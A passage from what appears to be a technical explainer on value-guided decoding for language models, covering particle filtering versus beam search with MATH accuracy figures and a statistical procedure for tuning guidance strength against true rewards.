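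A choice with low entropy can also be important. If entropy is in nats, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which is below the threshold, even when one token begins a refusal and the other a harmful answer. A simpler way to save computation is to guide at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues applied the value model at every second or fourth token and got rewards that matched or exceeded those from guiding every token at the same KL divergence. In dialogue, guiding every token took 4.4 times as long as guiding every fourth token.

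### Sampling instead of maximising

Beam search always keeps the highest scores. Particle filtering, a statistical method for tracking several hypotheses at once, keeps high-scored prefixes more often but leaves room for others. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, apply it to mathematical reasoning:

1. Extend each of N partial solutions by one step.
2. Score them with a process reward model.
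3. Draw N of them with replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(score).
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete.

Generating the text takes about as much compute as writing N complete solutions. The next table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64. "Parallel beams" is a beam search split into independent groups to preserve variety.

| Base model | Best-of-N | Parallel beams | Particle filtering |
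|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The gains over parallel beams are large for the Llama models and at most two points for the Qwen models. Random resampling may not account for all of these gains, since Puri and colleagues also introduced a new way to score a partial solution as a whole, which did better than the usual ways of combining step scores. They did not test ordinary beam search.

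Sampling still favors prefixes that the value model overrates, but less strongly than picking the highest score does. Suppose one prefix in 100 is doomed but scores 1, while the others score 0.5. If prefixes are resampled with probabilities proportional to exp(score), one round raises the doomed share from 1% to 1.6%, whereas best-of-16 would keep a doomed candidate 14.9% of the time. But if the overestimate persists, the effect compounds, and the doomed share reaches 60% after ten rounds. Resampling also loses variety by chance. One round with 64 equally scored prefixes leaves only about 41 different ones. In tests by Puri and colleagues, several independent groups of 16 generally did better than one large group.

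A developer can also reserve part of the budget for unguided responses. In the GSM8K results above, eight unguided samples cover 84.7% of problems and 16 cover 90.8%. Spending half of a 16-sample budget on guidance can therefore lower coverage by at most 6.1 points compared with unguided sampling, however bad the value model is. This protection depends on a checker that can recognise a correct solution. If the value model selects the final response, it may still pick an overrated guided one. Even then, the unguided responses are useful as a running control for the checks described earlier and as training data for the next round.

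### A procedure for tuning the strength

The tuning data need true rewards, such as checked answers or human judgements. A developer who instead tunes against the reward model used to train the value model cannot detect errors that both models share.

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that neither the value model nor the reward model has seen, one for tuning and one for the final comparison.
2. Fix a compute budget that includes the value model's work. Ten blocks of best-of-4 generate and score about as many tokens as four complete responses, so ordinary best-of-4 with the same scorer is a fair baseline. Where answers can be matched, include a majority vote over unguided samples.
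3. Start without guidance and increase λ or K in steps, for example by doubling. Use the same prompts at every setting, and record both the true reward and the estimated value.
4. Stop widening when the true reward stops rising, even if the estimated value continues to rise. Test one further doubling first, since a single flat result may be noise.
5. Among settings whose true rewards are too close to separate, choose the weakest.
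6. Compare the chosen setting with the unguided baseline on the second group of prompts. The best result from the tuning group is likely to be too high, because of the optimizer's curse.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error of the difference between two settings is at most √(d/N), where d is the share of the N prompts on which their outcomes differ. If they differ on 20% of prompts, detecting a gain of two percentage points at two standard errors takes about 2,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the developer should keep the unguided baseline unless guidance scores much higher.
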